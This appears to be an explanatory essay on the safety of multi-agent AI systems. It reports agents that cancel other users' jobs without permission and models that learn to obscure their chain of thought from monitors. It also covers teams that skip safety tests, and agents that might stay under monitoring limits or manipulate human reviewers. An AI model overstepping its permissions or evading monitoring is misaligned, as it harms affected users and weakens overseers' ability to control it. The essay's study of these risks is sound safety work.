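Reading an agent's reasoning has since become less reliable, according to *An Alien Mind* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The company rewards a model for good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reports that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. They also mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have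 to supervise many of those interactions.

In a composite system, the messages an orchestrator writes to its helpers are part of the system's reasoning, and engineers can record all of them. But when developers train the agents to write better messages, they also train them in how their reasoning should look. Dividing a system into agents that write to one another may therefore make more of its reasoning visible but make the visible part less trustworthy.

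Changes inside the model could hide more reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, describes the looped Transformer, a design that OpenAI used for part of GPT-6 Astra. The model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass can do some reasoning without producing text. Such designs have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have good reason to copy them. OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies, which might use the technique more extensively.

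In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* (2025), Herd also raises a problem with the goals themselves. He imagines a more capable future version of Claude that receives a goal from a user and sets itself subgoals. Only some kind of label marks the user's goal as the main one. The agent follows the labelled goal because training gave it a tendency to do so. Its real top-level goals are therefore whatever training produced, and nobody is sure what that is. The agent could notice this through the same reasoning that helps it work out what a user meant. The goals in the prompt show what someone asked the agent to do, which may differ from what it would do after thinking hard about its own motives.

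Herd still prefers this route to the alternatives, though he calls his latest thinking "a definite maybe". He now proposes that the first AGIs' central goal be to follow instructions. He thinks people can probably align language model agents until they are about as autonomous and competent as a human, after which "it gets really dicey". He acknowledges that an obedient AGI would let selfish people seize control, and that the method stops helping once an AGI has escaped human control.

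### Nine aligned agents and a missing test

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. They used five Claude models and built each team from copies of one model with a shared goal. The agent at the top of each team was therefore as well aligned as a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety target, which would bring the average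 cost to at least $1,445. Since no program could meet both targets, the result showed which one the agents had favoured.

Either a single agent wrote the whole program or a team did, with a project manager splitting the work into eight modules and giving each to a different coder. In a second task with the same structure, the agents built a system to recommend 50 news articles. The selection was supposed to attract many views and contain almost no misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false. The table shows how many percentage points the ordinary team scored below the single agent on safety.

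| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 lower | 15 lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 lower | 14 lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 17 lower |
| Mythos Preview | 59 lower | 3 lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

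Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after adjusting statistically for the three behaviours.

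For the news recommender, the same adjustment removed only 16% of the gap, a reduction that could be due to chance. The researchers also observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system's safety, and having coders report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and make one coder responsible for the finished system's safety, with permission to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, teams that did both caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams, and slightly more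 than single agents. On the recommender, the combination closed about two-thirds of the gap.

The two parts seem to work differently. Appointing a safety lead made teams more likely to test and repair the program. The document didn't, but it may have made each coder more cautious within its own module.

A similar remedy worked for teams of 11 or 12 Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. Teams running on most of the other models had trailed the single agent by less.

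These results count against Herd's suggestion that aligning the top agent is the key question. The manager ran on the same model as the single agent that did better, and making the manager responsible for safety concerns didn't reliably help. But the remedy that worked partly resembles his suggestion, because it gave one agent authority over the whole result, though that agent didn't have to be the one at the top.

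They also complicate his proposal to build agents whose central goal is to follow instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm. But eight perfectly obedient coders could each finish their own module, stop there, and together produce a dangerous program without disobeying anyone, unless somebody had also given an instruction that covered the whole program.

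The study used only Claude models, and its safety score was one-sided, because a program that treated every patient would have scored 100%. The teams struck a different balance between two legitimate targets, probably without noticing, rather than acting maliciously.

### One agent for each user

Agents that work for different people don't even share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of personal agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served all the users. They ran up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers tried to get fixes into a piece of software before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups placed a joint order or booking. Current models could easily handle each request alone, but the requests competed. The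 table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with agents that could message one another.

| Setting | One coordinator | An agent for each user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | A lead told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Software deadline (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
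| Clinic (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firm instructions to book a same-day visit |

With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Teams also rarely put the most valuable jobs first. A lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, even when it could only give advice.

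Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Someone who judged the group by its output would therefore count the interference as an improvement, although a user whose job was cancelled would say the system had wronged them.

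Communication wasn't the main problem for Opus 5's teams in the clinic. They did better when the agents couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes. In 57% of the missed cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had all the facts but still didn't make the booking. Better instructions raised the team's overall success rate to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's.

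The group orders failed for a more mechanical reason, because agents often completed an order before reading the messages about it. In each scenario, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent a message about the request, but the message had entered its context by then in only 47–67% of cases. When failed Opus 5 runs were repeated unchanged, 45.5% succeeded. Letting only a lead complete the order raised this to just 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

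Herd's view of the system works well here, because the researchers found the fault by tracing what information reached a component and largely fixed it without changing any agent's goals. The computing budget case fits Kulveit's view better, because knowing whom each agent serves helps explain why nobody set priorities for the group. Divided loyalty may not be the whole explanation, though, since the coordinator also had access to every request from the beginning.

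### The same habits with different results

Agents with the same goal and habits can still produce different results as a group. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services. To complete the maximum of eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to service A and at least two to service B.

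Suppose A can complete six jobs and B two, and each agent picks A three-quarters of the time. If the agents choose independently, the group will complete about 7.4 jobs on average. If they all make the same choice, it will complete six jobs when they pick A and two when they pick B, for an average of five. Studying one agent wouldn't reveal the difference, because each agent picks A just as often in both cases.

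In the experiment, all nine agents in some groups received the same number, while in other groups each agent received a different one. For two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, but the groups' results differed markedly. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same choice, so a developer who runs many of them has to consider what information they share as well as how each one behaves.

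### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing the interactions between agents. They focus mainly on patchwork AGI and note that most existing alignment methods assume a single powerful AI. Their plan has four layers: market design, agent safety, monitoring and regulation.

The market would be a controlled environment in which agents trade services, with guarded connections to the outside world. A tamper-proof record would store their actions, and trading would automatically slow or stop if activity rose suspiciously fast. Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee that rises with the amount of repetition.

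Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such a market is valuable only if it can affect the real world, and that every connection allowing this is also a possible way out. They want people to approve important actions, but agents could propose more of these than people could check, or manipulate the people checking them. Safety also costs money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Safety certificates might let careful agents charge more, but only if someone can estimate the risk of a complex task in advance.

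In the second layer, each agent must meet minimum standards before it enters the market. It should resist hostile instructions, run in its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping it also means finding and stopping every task it has passed to other agents. According to the paper, perfect containment may be impossible for an individual agent, and methods for examining a model's internals can't yet replace tests of its behaviour.

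Overseers would monitor the network as a whole for problems such as a sudden rise in ability or a cluster of agents gathering resources. Agents could learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so overseers would keep some limits secret and change them. People would be too slow to watch everything and would need AI monitors. Nobody yet knows how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one.

Regulation would add legal liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much computing power one group of agents can control. Enforcing the rules would require some central authority, and if powerful people or the network itself captured that authority, they could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

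The layers can catch each other's misses only if they mostly fail for different reasons. If four independent layers each missed 10% of harmful events, one event in 10,000 would get past all of them. If a shared flaw made all four miss the same 10%, one in ten would get through. A network in which the agents, their judges and their monitors all ran on the same model would be closer to the second case.

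Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see and restrict what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model. The experiments partly support this, since changes to roles, messages and permissions fixed several failures without retraining. But adding a lead agent solved the problem in the computing-budget task and barely helped with group orders, so general rules would be hard to write. The researchers also controlled every agent, whereas in an open network the agents' owners would have to accept the rules, and the owners most likely to cause harm would have the least reason to accept them.

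### Judging an automated firm

Imagine a food distributor run entirely by AI agents that buy from farms, set prices and send lorries to supermarkets. The firm would look aligned under either of two descriptions. An economist might describe it as a participant in a market and find that it obeys the law, honours its contracts and responds sensibly to prices. A decision theorist might describe it as a single agent maximising profit, which is what its owners asked for.

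Someone who studies cooperation would look at the firm together with its rivals. Suppose the firm delivers faster by inspecting its lorries less often. Its competitors, also run by AI, do the same to keep their customers. Soon every firm runs more dangerous lorries and none has gained an advantage. A biologist might compare the firm to an organism and notice that it has no reserves, because it has cut its spare stock and backup suppliers to save money. If a port closes for a week, the supermarkets will run out of food. Under both descriptions, the firm looks misaligned.

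The four verdicts are mostly compatible, because they concern different people and different periods. The firm serves its owners this year but endangers the public over ten years. A single agent that obeyed its owners could do the same, so the example doesn't show that the firm contains many agents. It does show that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom. It also shows why a developer should try more than one description of a system, since tests designed around the profit goal would probably never include a closed port.

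### When no single part is to blame

Suppose the sepsis software recommends discharging a hospital patient, who then dies. The manager divided the work as instructed, and every coder completed its module. Nobody ran the finished program on real patient records because nobody was assigned to.

If one company ran all nine agents, the law could hold the company responsible without deciding which agent was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law as a model because it can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity, instead of its employees. This treats the group as one agent for legal purposes, whether or not that helps anyone predict its behaviour.

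Assigning responsibility is harder if nine companies each supplied one agent, because there may be no firm accountable for the whole system. The plan would tie the identity of every agent, including those created by other agents, to a legal owner, and keep records that let investigators trace a harmful outcome back to the decision that caused it. The paper acknowledges that dividing responsibility among many actions is difficult even for a single agent.

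Records also trace actions better than omissions. In the hospital case, they would show nine agents following their instructions. The missing test would leave no entry, and each owner could truthfully say that its agent had done its job.

Insurance could compensate the patient's family without establishing who was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues also want insurers to charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without proper controls. An insurer could require every team to name one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, and the company that owns that agent. The team would then be more likely to run the test, and if it didn't, the family would know which company to sue.
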